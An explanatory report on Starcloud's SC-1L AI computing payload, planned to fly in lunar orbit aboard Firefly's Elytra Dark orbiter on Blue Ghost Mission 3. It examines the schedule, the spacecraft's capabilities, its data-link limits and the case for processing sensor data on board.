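# Starcloud's AI computing payload for lunar orbit on Firefly's Elytra spacecraft

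## What did Firefly and Starcloud announce?

SC-1L is a computer for running artificial intelligence in orbit around the Moon. Starcloud, an American startup, is supplying it, and the Texas space company Firefly Aerospace has agreed to carry it there on Elytra, Firefly's orbital spacecraft. Firefly announced the deal in a release dated September 30, 2026, *Firefly Aerospace Signs Starcloud as Commercial Customer*, and much of the press coverage followed on October 1. The launch is planned for no earlier than 2028.

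According to Firefly Aerospace's mission page, *Mission to the Moon’s Gruithuisen Domes*, Starcloud's SC-1L payload will take in data from Solux, the onboard vision system Firefly built for navigation and object tracking. SC-1L will run what Firefly calls "high-power AI computing" on those data in orbit, then send the results to Earth. Firefly hopes the test will validate the "core capabilities" of a future data center around the Moon, which could serve equipment on the surface and in orbit. Firefly presents the flight as the next step after Starcloud's first satellite, which ran an AI chip close to Earth in 2025.

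The spacecraft will be an Elytra Dark, the version of Elytra that Firefly sends to the Moon. It will carry Blue Ghost, Firefly's robotic lander, to lunar orbit and release it there to land at the Gruithuisen Domes, a group of volcanic hills on the Moon's near side. Firefly calls the whole flight Blue Ghost Mission 3. NASA is the main customer through Commercial Lunar Payload Services (CLPS), a program in which the agency pays companies to deliver its instruments to the Moon instead of building its own landers.

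Starcloud's payload, SC-1L, will stay in lunar orbit aboard Elytra. Of the mission's eight payloads, the six sponsored by NASA will operate on the surface and the two commercial ones will operate in orbit. The other commercial payload is COLLINS, a navigation experiment that QASCOM developed for the Italian Space Agency. Firefly added it seven weeks after the Starcloud deal, as Schnautz (2026) reported for the company in *Firefly Aerospace Adds QASCOM as Commercial Customer on Elytra for Lunar Orbit*. The launch was still planned for no earlier than 2028.

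"No earlier than 2028" rules out a launch in 2027 but allows one in 2029 or 2030. Some of the coverage was less careful. Boyle (2026), in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*, written for the technology news site GeekWire, reported that the demonstration would take place "in 2028". Comoglio (2026), in *Firefly Aerospace and Starcloud Plan Lunar AI Computing Mission*, reported that the payload would reach lunar orbit "by 2028", which turns the earliest possible date into a deadline. Firefly itself had been more definite in June 2025, when its *New Ocula imaging service offers high-resolution ultraviolet and visible spectrum imaging* described the same mission as "set to launch in 2028". Computing will begin some time after launch, because SC-1L has to wait until Blue Ghost finishes its work on the surface.

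### A guest on someone else's spacecraft

SC-1L is a hosted payload, meaning equipment that one company flies on another company's spacecraft, using the host's electrical power, pointing and radio link. Starcloud therefore doesn't have to build a spacecraft that can get to the Moon, or find a rocket for it. In exchange, it gives up a good deal of control, because SC-1L has to fly on Elytra's schedule and share power and radio time with whatever else is aboard. Firefly planned for Elytra to host payloads from the beginning. When Firefly Aerospace (2023) introduced the vehicle line, it offered to host, deliver and service customers' equipment between Earth and the Moon and beyond.

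The payload most likely does its computing on a GPU, or graphics processing unit. Chip designers developed GPUs to draw images on screens, which takes many simple calculations done at the same time. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, so GPUs now do most of the world's AI computing.

Training builds an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using examples. Inference applies the finished model to new data, for instance to pick out another spacecraft in a camera frame, and usually takes far less computing than training. Firefly uses neither term for SC-1L, but the job it describes, processing sensor data, sounds like inference.

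Firefly's lunar imaging service, Ocula, will also run AI in lunar orbit. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, Ocula's computer is to analyze images there and send only the most relevant information to Earth. This avoids transmitting large volumes of raw data, which can take weeks or months to process.

Elytra will not be an orbital data center, which is a satellite or group of satellites whose main job is computing. Readers are likely to misread the announcement on this point, since Boyle's summary calls the payload a "prototype data center" and the page's title omits "prototype". Firefly has agreed to carry one computing payload on a spacecraft that will also deliver a lander, relay the lander's signals, host COLLINS and photograph the Moon. A data center on Earth may hold many thousands of GPUs and serve unrelated customers, whereas the only data source Firefly has announced for SC-1L is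 a vision system on the same spacecraft.

Firefly calls the data center a "future" one and says SC-1L will demonstrate capabilities for it, which is more careful wording than the headlines use. *Starcloud отправит ИИ-модуль на лунную орбиту на борту космического аппарата Firefly Aerospace* (Darth Sahara, 2026) explicitly describes SC-1L as a technology demonstration, not a full lunar data center. The article appeared on the Russian technology site iXBT and draws on GeekWire's report.

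"In orbit" also covers very different places. Low Earth orbit, where Starcloud's first satellite flew, extends up to about 2,000 km above the ground. The Moon is about 384,400 km away on average. Radio and laser signals travel at the speed of light, roughly 300,000 km per second, so the one-way delay to a spacecraft near the Moon is

384,400 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 1.3 seconds,

and a question and its answer take at least 2.6 seconds between them. For a satellite 500 km overhead the one-way figure is under two thousandths of a second. A delay of a second or two is no great trouble for someone waiting for a map. It matters more for a spacecraft that has to react to something nearby. The journey is longer as well. A rocket reaches low Earth orbit in minutes, while Firefly planned on 45 days for its first lander's trip to the Moon.

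### The two companies

Firefly builds rockets, landers and orbital spacecraft in central Texas. It dates its founding to 2017 and has traded on the Nasdaq since its public offering in August 2025. Its reputation rests largely on the flight of its first Blue Ghost lander, which touched down on the Moon on March 2, 2025. Firefly has since described itself as the first commercial company to land there successfully. The claim depends on the word "successfully", because another American company, Intuitive Machines, had put a lander on the surface a year before, but it tipped over.

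Blue Ghost stayed upright. *Ghost Riders in the Sky* (2025), from the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), reports that the lander delivered 10 instruments and operated for one lunar day (about 14 Earth days). TACC is a University of Texas supercomputing center that had helped Firefly with rocket simulations. In June 2026, Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced a $144 million NASA CLPS contract for what it counted as its sixth contracted lunar mission.

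That record is for the Blue Ghost lander, though, and SC-1L will ride on the Elytra orbiter. As of mid-November 2026, no Elytra had reached the Moon. Schnautz describes the one that will host Starcloud as the second that Firefly will put into lunar orbit, after another on an upcoming mission to the far side. Firefly says Elytra and Blue Ghost share the hardware and systems that worked in 2025. That justifies some confidence in the parts, but less in a vehicle that has to keep running in lunar orbit for years.

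Before its agreement with Starcloud, Firefly Aerospace announced one with Klepsydra Technologies in April 2024 to demonstrate edge computing in space, which means processing data near the sensor that collects it. The arrangement with NVIDIA for Ocula came two years later. Firefly has also expanded its data business by buying the defense software company SciTec in 2025 and Space-ng, which works on autonomous space operations, in June 2026. A payload that processes Firefly's own sensor data fits that direction, whether or not lunar data centers succeed.

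Starcloud is much younger than Firefly. It was founded in 2024 under the name Lumen Orbit, according to *Starcloud (Lumen Orbit)* (2024), an entry in Factories in Space's directory of space businesses. The company makes its payloads in Redmond, Washington, near Seattle. Its early backers included the startup accelerator Y Combinator and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that finances technology of interest to American intelligence agencies.

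Starcloud has usually described its business as based near Earth. In a September 2025 release, Starcloud and Mission Space summarized the product as GPU clusters in low Earth orbit that provide AI computing for a wide range of uses. The lunar payload departs somewhat from that. Customers on Earth could in principle rent computing from a satellite a few hundred kilometers up, but a data center orbiting the Moon would mainly serve machines and people there, and there are few of either so far.

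Starcloud's schedule has slipped modestly before. In a launch note on Y Combinator's site, the company said it had booked its first launch for May 2025, but by that September the date was late 2025. The satellite, Starcloud-1, flew that year with an Nvidia H100, a type of GPU that data centers on the ground use. The law firm Milbank's *Space Business Review August 2026* (2026) lists a $250 million funding round for Starcloud on August 21, 2026, about six weeks before the lunar deal. Starcloud has also asked American regulators for permission to deploy up to 88,000 satellites, so SC-1L is a very small part of its plans.

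### What the companies have not disclosed

Firefly's mission page describes SC-1L in three sentences, which cover the task, the source of the data and the purpose of the test. The page omits at least five facts that an engineer would want when judging whether the test will be hard, or an investor when judging whether it matters.

- The chip model. Firefly refers to SC-1L only as a "processor" and an "AI compute payload". The trade site behind The Datatech Times' *Firefly Aerospace signs Starcloud for lunar-orbit AI compute demo* (2026) calls it a "GPU payload", in an article that an AI tool drafted from the company's announcement and an editor then checked. That makes a GPU likely without identifying which one.
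- The mass. There is no figure. GeekWire ran an artist's conception from Firefly with the payload highlighted in purple on the side of Elytra, but a rendering is a poor guide to size.
- The power. Firefly has published no wattage. The phrase "high-power AI computing" could refer to the electricity SC-1L draws or simply to fast computing.
- The price. Firefly does publish the value of some contracts, including NASA's $179 million for the delivery to the Gruithuisen Domes and a rocket engine deal with the satellite company AST SpaceMobile worth more than $1.3 billion. The lack of a number for Starcloud would fit a contract too small to advertise, though companies have other reasons to keep prices to themselves.
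- The length of operation. COLLINS, on the same spacecraft, has six months of operations with an option to extend. Firefly has attached no such period to SC-1L. It does expect Elytra to stay in lunar orbit for five years, which caps the time available and tells us little about how much of it Starcloud will get.

There is little evidence that SC-1L will use either of the two chips already mentioned in connection with this story. One is the H100 that flew on Starcloud-1 in 2025. Starcloud may well use an H100 or a successor again, but that flight is weak evidence about a payload for 2028 or later, on a different spacecraft with different power limits. The other is the NVIDIA Jetson, a compact computer for robots and similar machines. In April 2026 Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced that a Jetson module would go to lunar orbit on an Elytra, so the two stories are easy to confuse. That Jetson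 is on the Ocula telescopes, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory supplied. It is part of Firefly's imaging service and has no announced connection with SC-1L.

Firefly calls the payload "SC-1L", where the L presumably stands for "lunar". GeekWire's caption calls it "SC-1", which looks like an abbreviation of Starcloud-1, the satellite that flew in 2025.

Firefly's mission page is also silent on which AI models SC-1L will run, and on who will use the results once they reach Earth.

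## How will the payload reach lunar orbit, and when will it run?

SC-1L's demonstration can't begin until roughly two months after launch, because Elytra first has to deliver the Blue Ghost lander and support its work on the surface. Firefly has planned a 2028 launch since at least mid-2025. But no Elytra Dark has flown yet, and the pace of Firefly's first two lunar missions suggests a launch around the end of 2028, in which case the demonstration would run in 2029.

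### From the launch pad to lunar orbit

Firefly Aerospace doesn't name a rocket on its page for the mission. The most likely choice is SpaceX's Falcon 9, which launched the first Blue Ghost and will also launch the second, according to SatNews' *Firefly Aerospace Prepares for Blue Ghost Mission 2 Following Historic Lunar Success* (2026). Elytra Dark is also compatible with Eclipse, Firefly's own medium-sized rocket, but the company is still developing it. Firefly lists that work among the risks to its outlook, according to Jspace News' *Firefly Aerospace's third-quarter revenue more than triples* (2026).

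Blue Ghost Mission 2 is the best guide to the trip because it pairs the same two spacecraft as Mission 3. Firefly Aerospace's *America's 1st Mission on the Moon's Far Side* describes a stack 6.9 meters high that will circle Earth three and a half times at varying altitudes before a trans-lunar injection burn sends it toward the Moon. Blue Ghost will land about 44 days after launch. Apollo crews made the crossing in about three days, but a robotic mission has no crew to supply, and the slower schedule gives engineers time to check the spacecraft while it is still near Earth. Evertiq's *Firefly wins $75M subcontract to deliver drones to Moon's south pole* (2026) reports a 45-day transit for another Elytra flight, so Mission 3 will probably take about as long.

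After Elytra releases the lander in lunar orbit, the lander will use its own engines to descend to the Gruithuisen Domes, hills that appear to be made of silica-rich volcanic rock, which is unusual on the Moon. Geologists can't yet explain how the domes formed. A rover from Honeybee Robotics will examine one of them, the Gamma Dome, with an infrared camera system and a spectrometer that measures gamma rays and neutrons. NASA's other equipment includes a robotic arm that scoops and sieves soil, a low-frequency radio telescope, a neutron detector and a test of new solar cells.

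Firefly plans for the lander to operate for a little over 14 days, during which Elytra will relay its signals to Earth. The relay is essential on Mission 2 because the far side of the Moon never faces Earth, but Mission 3's landing site, the Gruithuisen Domes, is on the near side. According to Firefly Aerospace's *Lunar Delivery & Operations*, Blue Ghost can send data either directly to Earth or through a relay. The relay may therefore be more of a convenience on Mission 3, although it still takes priority over Elytra's other work while the lander is operating.

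SC-1L's turn comes afterwards. Firefly Aerospace places the operation of both commercial payloads "following the mission", and Darth Sahara likewise reports that Starcloud's experiment will start once Blue Ghost's main mission has ended. Using Mission 2's transit time, the earliest start is about

44 days to landing + 14 days on the surface = 58 days after launch.

The demonstration could start much later. In the November release on COLLINS, Schnautz says Elytra will complete six months of work for that payload and then stay in lunar orbit for five years of Ocula imaging, but doesn't say where SC-1L fits in. If Starcloud had to wait for COLLINS to finish, its demonstration would start about eight months after launch. There is no obvious technical reason to wait. A navigation receiver such as COLLINS normally needs little power, so the two payloads could probably alternate from the beginning.

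SC-1L can run even if Blue Ghost fails to land safely. If the lander crashed after leaving Elytra, the orbiter would have one fewer user to serve, and SC-1L might start early. A failed separation would be much worse for Starcloud, because Elytra would have to carry the lander's extra mass for the rest of its life. A failure of the rocket, or of the burn that puts the joined spacecraft into lunar orbit, would prevent the demonstration.

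### Elytra Dark's design and flight record

Elytra comes in three versions. Dawn is the light version for work near Earth, Dusk has more power and propulsion, and Dark is the largest, with enough propulsion to carry a lander to the Moon. Firefly Aerospace's *In-Space Services* lists eight thrusters for Elytra Dark, with a combined thrust of 1,600 newtons. They burn monomethylhydrazine with an oxidizer called MON-3. The two liquids can be stored for years without refrigeration, and they ignite on contact, so the engines need no spark. Small cold-gas jets and reaction wheels control the spacecraft's orientation. The wheels are flywheels that turn the spacecraft as they speed up or slow down.

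Firefly rates Elytra Dark for a payload of up to 3,300 kg. Its lander page lists a lower limit of 2,700 kg for the mass Elytra can help bring to lunar orbit, which may be more relevant here. Blue Ghost will take up nearly all of either limit.

Engineers describe a spacecraft's range by its delta-v, the total change in speed it can make before its propellant runs out. Firefly gives more than 1,100 m/s with a 3,300 kg payload, more than 2,100 m/s with 1,000 kg and more than 2,900 m/s with 300 kg. The rocket equation connects these figures to the size of the vehicle:

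Δv = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass).

An exhaust speed of about 3,000 m/s is typical for these propellants. With that assumption, an Elytra that weighs about 850 kg empty and holds about 1,850 kg of propellant matches all three of Firefly's figures to within about 1%. For the heaviest payload, the stack would start at 850 + 1,850 + 3,300 = 6,000 kg and finish at 4,150 kg, so

3,000 m/s × ln(6,000 ÷ 4,150) ≈ 1,106 m/s.

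These masses are estimates and do not come from Firefly. They suggest that Elytra has little room for a "data center", since one rack of current AI servers can weigh more than a tonne, which is more than the spacecraft weighs without propellant.

The same equation gives an idea of how long Elytra could keep working. Braking into a low lunar orbit usually takes 800 to 900 m/s. If Elytra needed 900 m/s for this with a full load, about 300 kg of propellant would remain for five years of operation. Without the lander, the spacecraft would weigh only a little over a tonne, so the remaining propellant could change its velocity by nearly 900 m/s more. The real reserve will be smaller if Elytra also provides part of the push out of Earth orbit, and larger if Blue Ghost weighs less than the maximum.

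Elytra Dark has up to 2,400 watts of electrical power, but Firefly doesn't specify how much is left for payloads after the spacecraft runs its own computers, heaters and radios. From lunar orbit, the spacecraft can send data to Earth at 10 megabits per second and receive it at 125 kilobits per second. Firefly quotes 100 megabits per second for the smaller Elytra Dusk, but that is from geostationary orbit, which is about a tenth as far from Earth as the Moon is.

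The slow link up to the spacecraft may affect Starcloud more than the faster one down. A file of one gigabyte is eight billion bits, and sending it to Elytra would take

8,000,000,000 bits ÷ 125,000 bits per second = 64,000 seconds,

or almost 18 hours of uninterrupted transmission. Many AI models are several times that size. Starcloud will therefore want to load its models before launch and limit itself to small corrections afterwards. On a satellite near Earth with a faster radio link, engineers can replace a model that performs badly. In lunar orbit they may have to live with it.

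Firefly Aerospace says Elytra shares parts with the first Blue Ghost, including the core avionics (the computers and electronics that run the spacecraft), the carbon composite structures and the Spectre engines. Elytra uses the Spectres as its main engines. On Blue Ghost, they were the small thrusters that controlled the final descent, according to Firefly Aerospace's *DIU Sinequone*.

Those parts have run in space for only about two months, from Blue Ghost's launch on January 15, 2025, until its work ended in mid-March. Firefly wants Elytra to run roughly thirty times as long. Mission 2 will also be the first attempt to fly the lander and orbiter as a stack, separate them, and use an Elytra to brake into lunar orbit. The smaller Elytra Dawn provides little evidence, since in June 2026 Firefly still listed its demonstration for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit as upcoming.

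If Mission 2 flies in 2027 and Mission 3 in 2028, engineers will know by then whether an Elytra can deliver a lander, but they will have at most two years of data on how well one lasts. Firefly gives the lifetime as "up to 5 years" on its lander page and "more than five years" for a later mission. It is safest to treat the five-year figure as a design goal.

### Sharing the spacecraft

After the lander has finished, Elytra will still have at least three users: COLLINS, SC-1L and Firefly's imaging service, Ocula.

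COLLINS is a QASCOM receiver for navigation signals. GPS and similar satellites broadcast toward Earth, but some of their signal passes the planet's edge and reaches the Moon, where it is very faint. An earlier QASCOM receiver, LuGRE, flew on Blue Ghost Mission 1 and was the first to track these signals from the lunar surface. COLLINS will try to track them from lunar orbit, along with signals from navigation services planned for the Moon, including the European Space Agency's Moonlight. The aim is to let future spacecraft work out their own position near the Moon. NASA paid for LuGRE's ride through CLPS, but COLLINS will fly under a commercial contract with Firefly, as part of a joint investment by QASCOM and the Italian Space Agency.

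Firefly Aerospace doesn't explain on its mission page how the three will share power, pointing and radio time, but their needs suggest where they will conflict.

Pointing looks like the hardest to share. Ocula's telescopes have to face whatever they are photographing, usually the lunar surface. COLLINS has to pick up signals from the direction of Earth, where Elytra's radio also has to point, and the solar panels have to face the Sun. SC-1L has little to aim, except perhaps a radiator, but its data come from the Solux vision system, whose view depends partly on which way Elytra is facing. Starcloud may therefore get plenty of images of whatever Ocula's schedule puts in view, but have to request any others.

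At 10 megabits per second, Elytra can send 4.5 gigabytes an hour to Earth. In a low orbit, the Moon would block the signal for part of nearly every circuit, and Firefly also has to book time on ground antennas. Eight hours of contact a day would be enough to send 36 gigabytes. Ocula's images could take up most of that, even after processing on board. SC-1L should need only a small share if it sends results instead of raw images, though Starcloud will also want some of the original images to check the results.

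Power is the resource SC-1L could use most heavily. A powerful AI chip can draw several hundred of Elytra's 2,400 watts, so Firefly may prefer to run it in short sessions while the telescopes are idle. Starcloud would be in a weak position to object, because Ocula is Firefly's own product and the reason for keeping Elytra in orbit for five years, while SC-1L is one customer's experiment. A demonstration could succeed with a few hours of computing a week, but it would be less informative about a data center, which has to run almost all the time to pay for itself.

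### Will it fly in 2028?

Firefly won the NASA contract for the mission on December 18, 2024. Firefly Aerospace's *Firefly Awarded $177 Million NASA Contract for Mission to the Moon's South* (July 2025) gave 2028 as the launch year. *CLPS Flight*, an entry in NASA's launch schedule, still listed 2028 in January 2026. Firefly still gives 2028, but now only as the earliest possible year.

In July 2025, Firefly expected to launch Mission 2 in 2026, but the date has since slipped. Space Launch Now's tracker page, *Blue Ghost Lunar Lander Mission 2*, listed the launch in January as no earlier than November 2026. In March the page changed this to late in the fourth quarter, and on August 15 to no earlier than 2027. Firefly now uses the 2027 date too, and NASA's *Moon Base* lists the flight for that year, so Mission 2 had not launched as of late November 2026.

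Firefly Aerospace's *Firefly Lights the Way to Lunar Data Services* (March 2026) referred to "annual missions to the Moon", but the company is not yet launching annually. Its first mission launched in January 2025, and the next will launch in 2027 at the earliest. The article also says that Mission 1 took four years, which is more useful for estimating a date. Mission 2 will have taken almost as long if it launches at the start of 2027, since NASA awarded its main contract in March 2023. If Mission 3 also takes four years from its award, it would launch in December 2028. SC-1L can start two months later, so the first results would arrive around February 2029.

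Two missions are a weak basis for a forecast, and Firefly has reasons to expect to go faster. Mission 3 reuses a lander design that has worked. In September 2026, the company opened a cleanroom where it can assemble up to 12 landers and orbiters at once. In December, Dinner (2026) reported in *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch* that the south pole mission after this one had passed its critical design review, where engineers agree that a design is ready to build.

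Firefly's schedule is also crowded. Its chief executive, Jason Kim, told investors in November that the company had "five Moon missions running in parallel", Jspace News reported. Two other missions are planned for the same year as Mission 3: MoonFall, in which an Elytra will deliver four NASA drones to the south pole no earlier than 2028, and the accelerated Blue Ghost flight that Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced in June. Firefly will have launched at most two Moon missions before 2028, and it would then need to launch three in a single year. If engineers or test equipment run short, at least one mission will have to wait, and that seems unlikely to be the Blue Ghost flight, which NASA bought specifically for speed.

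A serious problem on Mission 2 would be worse than a shortage of staff. Mission 3 uses the same stack, so Firefly would have to find the cause and fix it in hardware it may already have built. Each month of delay to Mission 2 also leaves less time to learn from that flight before Mission 3.

Firefly running out of money looks like a smaller risk. It had $534.7 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and used $85.3 million in the third quarter. At that rate the money would last a little over six quarters, into the spring of 2028, uncomfortably close to the launch. But Firefly has since signed its engine deal with AST SpaceMobile, which will pay partly in cash and partly in shares, and Firefly also had an unused credit line.

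Starcloud also faces some schedule risk, because it must deliver SC-1L in time for Firefly to install and test it. Hosted payloads rarely delay NASA missions, and Firefly could fly without SC-1L if it were late.

### Approvals and the end of Elytra's life

The company operating the rocket must apply for a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a commercial launch from the United States. As part of the licensing process, the FAA reviews the payload and consults other agencies about whether it could endanger public safety, national security or the country's international obligations. As private American spacecraft, Elytra and Blue Ghost also need permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to transmit. Because SC-1L will use Elytra's radio, Starcloud probably won't need its own transmitter license for this flight.

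Neither approval should be difficult. Firefly's first lander went through the same system, and reviewers should have few concerns about a computer that makes no transmissions and carries no propellant. The applications still take months, and Firefly's mission page doesn't give their status.

The FCC also asks applicants how they will dispose of a spacecraft, which is harder to answer at the Moon than near Earth. Air drag eventually slows a satellite in a low enough Earth orbit until it burns up, but the Moon has no atmosphere to do this. Dense rock under some of the Moon's plains makes its gravity uneven. Over months or years, this distorts most low orbits until the spacecraft hits the ground, unless operators correct the orbit with regular small burns.

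When Elytra's propellant runs low, Firefly can steer the spacecraft into the lunar surface at a place where it will do no harm, raise it to a more stable orbit, or, if enough propellant remains, send it away from the Moon. Firefly's description of the mission doesn't include a disposal plan. Each option requires holding back some propellant, and SC-1L will go wherever Elytra goes.

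## What will the payload compute, and why not send the data to Earth?

SC-1L will most likely find and track objects in pictures from Elytra's navigation cameras. The cameras can take pictures far faster than Elytra's radio can send them to Earth, which is the main argument for processing them in lunar orbit. That argument holds for some jobs, such as searching for faint spacecraft, but for many others engineers could compress the pictures, take fewer of them or use a much smaller processor than those in data centers.

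### From the camera to Earth

Solux's cameras pass their pictures to a small central computer that Firefly calls the base unit. SC-1L will then process the data from Solux, and Elytra will transmit the results. Firefly hasn't said what form the data will be in when SC-1L receives them. They might be raw pictures, compressed video, or only the pictures in which the base unit has detected something.

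Firefly developed its vision systems for places where spacecraft can't rely on GPS. Firefly Aerospace's *Spacecraft Autonomy* describes several ways to navigate with a camera instead. Far from any surface, the software uses images of stars and nearby bodies. The stars are so distant that their pattern gives only the spacecraft's orientation, but the Moon's apparent size and position against them also give the spacecraft's location. Closer to the ground, the software uses terrain-relative navigation. It generates an image of the surface as it should look from the spacecraft's estimated position, compares this with the camera's image, and corrects the estimate until the two match.

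Blue Ghost navigated this way during its descent in March 2025. The software also detected craters, rocks and slopes missing from existing maps, and twice steered the lander away from hazards.

Tracking another spacecraft is harder, because a single picture shows its direction but usually not its distance. The software has to follow the spacecraft through many pictures and work out which orbit would produce that series of directions. Elytra won't land or dock after it releases Blue Ghost, so tracking and navigation are the most likely tasks for SC-1L.

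### Where Solux came from

Solux is almost certainly a new name for Sol3, a system that Firefly acquired with Space-ng. *Spacecraft Autonomy* describes Firefly's cameras and AI computer as "formerly known as Space-ng Sol3", and by November the company's website listed "Solux Vision" among its spacecraft products. Firefly Aerospace's August brochure, *Integrated Vision System for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2026), still used the old name. Firefly probably renamed the system shortly before announcing the Starcloud deal.

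According to Firefly Aerospace (2026), Space-ng began in 2024 as a spinoff of Farm-ng, a company that makes camera-guided robots for farms. Its chief executive, Ethan Rublee, now oversees Firefly's spacecraft software.

Firefly calls its vision systems "proven" on the first Blue Ghost mission, but this is true only of the software. In August 2025, five months after the landing, Space Daily reported that Sol3 had passed its spaceflight tests and that Space-ng would deliver the first flight units that quarter. Blue Ghost must therefore have run the software on other hardware. The cameras and base unit may still have flown several times by 2028.

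According to the August brochure, Sol3's base unit weighs less than 0.75 kg, draws at most 30 watts and supports up to 12 cameras, six of them at once. Each camera can take more than 30 pictures a second at 12.4 megapixels. The base unit has 1 terabyte of storage and can perform 15 trillion operations a second. SC-1L will add computing power to a system that already runs neural networks, for instance to estimate the position and orientation of a nearby spacecraft.

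The connection between the two computers could be a bottleneck. At 30 pictures a second and 10 bits per pixel, one camera produces

12.4 million pixels × 10 bits × 30 = 3.7 billion bits per second.

The fastest general data connection on the base unit is gigabit Ethernet, which carries 1 billion bits a second. If Firefly uses that connection on Elytra, SC-1L can receive only about eight uncompressed pictures a second from one camera, or one or two a second from each of six. At higher rates, the base unit would have to select or compress the pictures before sending them to SC-1L.

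### One camera against one radio

Suppose a single Solux camera takes one picture a second, with 8 bits, or one byte, for each pixel. This is a modest setting, at about a thirtieth of the camera's top speed. Over a day, the camera produces

12.4 million bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.07 terabytes.

The camera's pictures would fill the base unit's storage in about 22 hours. At 10 megabits a second, Elytra's radio could send 108 gigabytes a day by transmitting constantly, or 36 gigabytes by transmitting for eight hours. Those 36 gigabytes are about 3% of what the camera produces in a day, so at eight hours a day, one day of pictures would take about a month to send.

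Firefly's first lander sent back much less. Firefly puts the total at nearly 120 gigabytes over 45 days of travel and two weeks on the Moon, an average of 2 gigabytes a day. NASA reported that the lander had generated 13 gigabytes when it left Earth orbit, more than three weeks after launch. The other 107 gigabytes came in the next five weeks, at about 3 gigabytes a day.

One slow camera would produce about 30 times as much data as Elytra's radio can send to Earth. It would produce 500 times what Blue Ghost sent, but that comparison is a weaker guide to what a lunar mission can send, because Blue Ghost's total also depended on how much data its instruments produced and how much its operators wanted.

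The results would be much smaller than the pictures. SC-1L might use 50 bytes to describe each object it detects, including the time, the position in the picture, the type of object and how confident the model is. With 20 objects in every picture, a day of results would come to

50 bytes × 20 objects × 86,400 pictures ≈ 86 megabytes,

which Elytra could send in a little over a minute. An operator who wanted to follow only two or three spacecraft might need a few kilobytes a day.

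### Ways around a slow radio

Compression is the most obvious alternative, and Solux already includes it. Video compression stores mainly what changes from one picture to the next, and it can often shrink ordinary footage by a factor of 20 to 50. A factor of 20 would reduce the day's pictures to 54 gigabytes, still too much for eight hours of contact, while a factor of 50 would reduce them to 21 gigabytes, which would fit easily.

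But strong compression removes faint detail whose loss viewers wouldn't normally notice. A distant spacecraft may show up as one or two pixels slightly brighter than the black around them, so compression could erase the object SC-1L is looking for.

Taking fewer pictures also works. One uncompressed picture every 30 seconds comes to 35.7 gigabytes a day, just within Elytra's limit of 36. If Elytra orbits at 100 km and uses a Solux lens with a 64-by-51-degree field of view, each picture covers roughly 125 km by 95 km of the surface. The spacecraft moves about 46 km between pictures, so nearly every spot below it would still appear in two of them. One picture a second would be more than mapping needs, but it could be too slow for tracking a spacecraft that crosses the view in a few seconds.

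Elytra's radio is also slow for a lunar orbiter. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which has mapped the Moon since 2009, can send up to 100 megabits a second. In 2013 a NASA experiment on another lunar orbiter reached 622 megabits a second with a laser. At that speed, the camera's 1.07 terabytes would take less than four hours to send.

A laser beam spreads out less than a radio beam, so more of its energy reaches the receiver. But clouds block it, and the spacecraft has to aim it very precisely. Both links that Firefly lists for Elytra Dark in lunar orbit use radio. A laser terminal or SC-1L would add mass and cost, and neither Firefly nor Starcloud has published the figures needed to compare the two options on price.

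Relay satellites would mainly help when Elytra is out of contact with Earth. If it orbits at 100 km, the Moon blocks its view of Earth for about 46 minutes of every two-hour orbit. The European Space Agency's planned Moonlight satellites are meant to relay communications and provide navigation signals. ESA's *Firefly to take Lunar Pathfinder to the Moon* (2023) describes an early step, Lunar Pathfinder, a relay satellite from the British company SSTL that will travel on Blue Ghost Mission 2. It will pass data to commercial ground stations on Earth, according to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

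Even continuous coverage would only triple the data Elytra could send each day, to 108 gigabytes, unless the connection also became faster. A relay might not be faster, since SSTL's *Lunar Pathfinder Service Guide* says that data rates depend on the customer's location and equipment.

Together, these measures could reduce the data to about 21 gigabytes a day, assuming one picture every five seconds and tenfold compression. An operator who could accept those losses could send all of it to Earth with Elytra's existing radio.

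None of this removes the 46-minute delay while Elytra is behind the Moon. The delay doesn't matter for a map, which people may use for years, but it could be too long if an unknown spacecraft were approaching. Processing data on board lets Elytra react at once, although that may need only the base unit.

Sending only results can lose useful data, because the software keeps only what it is programmed to detect. Blue Ghost's pictures of the lunar sunset gave scientists new data on a faint glow along the horizon, which the Apollo 17 astronaut Eugene Cernan had documented decades earlier. A model that detected only craters and spacecraft would have discarded that data. NVIDIA says scientists are still processing the mission's images and video.

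NASA also paid $10 million for extra data that Firefly had collected on that mission. Even if that bought all 120 gigabytes, NASA paid about $83,000 a gigabyte, so Firefly has a good reason to send as many original pictures to Earth as it can.

Operators could combine the two approaches by having Solux store a day of original pictures while SC-1L sends a short list of what it has found. People on Earth could then request the pictures they want. A request contains very little data, so even Elytra's slow link from Earth could handle it.

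### How large a chip does the work need?

Firefly already plans to process images in lunar orbit on a smaller chip, the Jetson in its Ocula telescopes, using software from its subsidiary SciTec. The telescopes will take ultraviolet and visible-light images to map landing sites, find minerals and track objects near the Moon. One of the minerals is ilmenite, which can indicate the presence of helium-3, a rare form of helium that some companies hope to mine.

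SC-1L will process data in lunar orbit because the link to Earth is limited. Firefly Aerospace gave the same reason for the Jetson (2026) and, earlier, for the Klepsydra agreement (2024).

Ocula will debut on Blue Ghost Mission 2, and Firefly Aerospace's *Ocula* now gives 2027 as the start of the service. If that flight goes well, Firefly will know before SC-1L launches whether a Jetson works in lunar orbit. Starcloud's payload will probably be the third AI computer on its Elytra, after the Solux base unit and Ocula's processor.

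Firefly hasn't said which Jetson model Ocula uses, and SC-1L's chip is also unknown, so the table compares plausible examples, including the H100, the type of GPU that flew on Starcloud-1.

| Processor | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Maximum power | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solux base unit (as Sol3) | 15 | 30 W | 8 GB |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 275 | 60 W | 64 GB |
| Jetson T5000 (Thor) | about 1,035 | 130 W | 128 GB |
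| H100, PCIe version | about 3,000 | 350 W | 80 GB |

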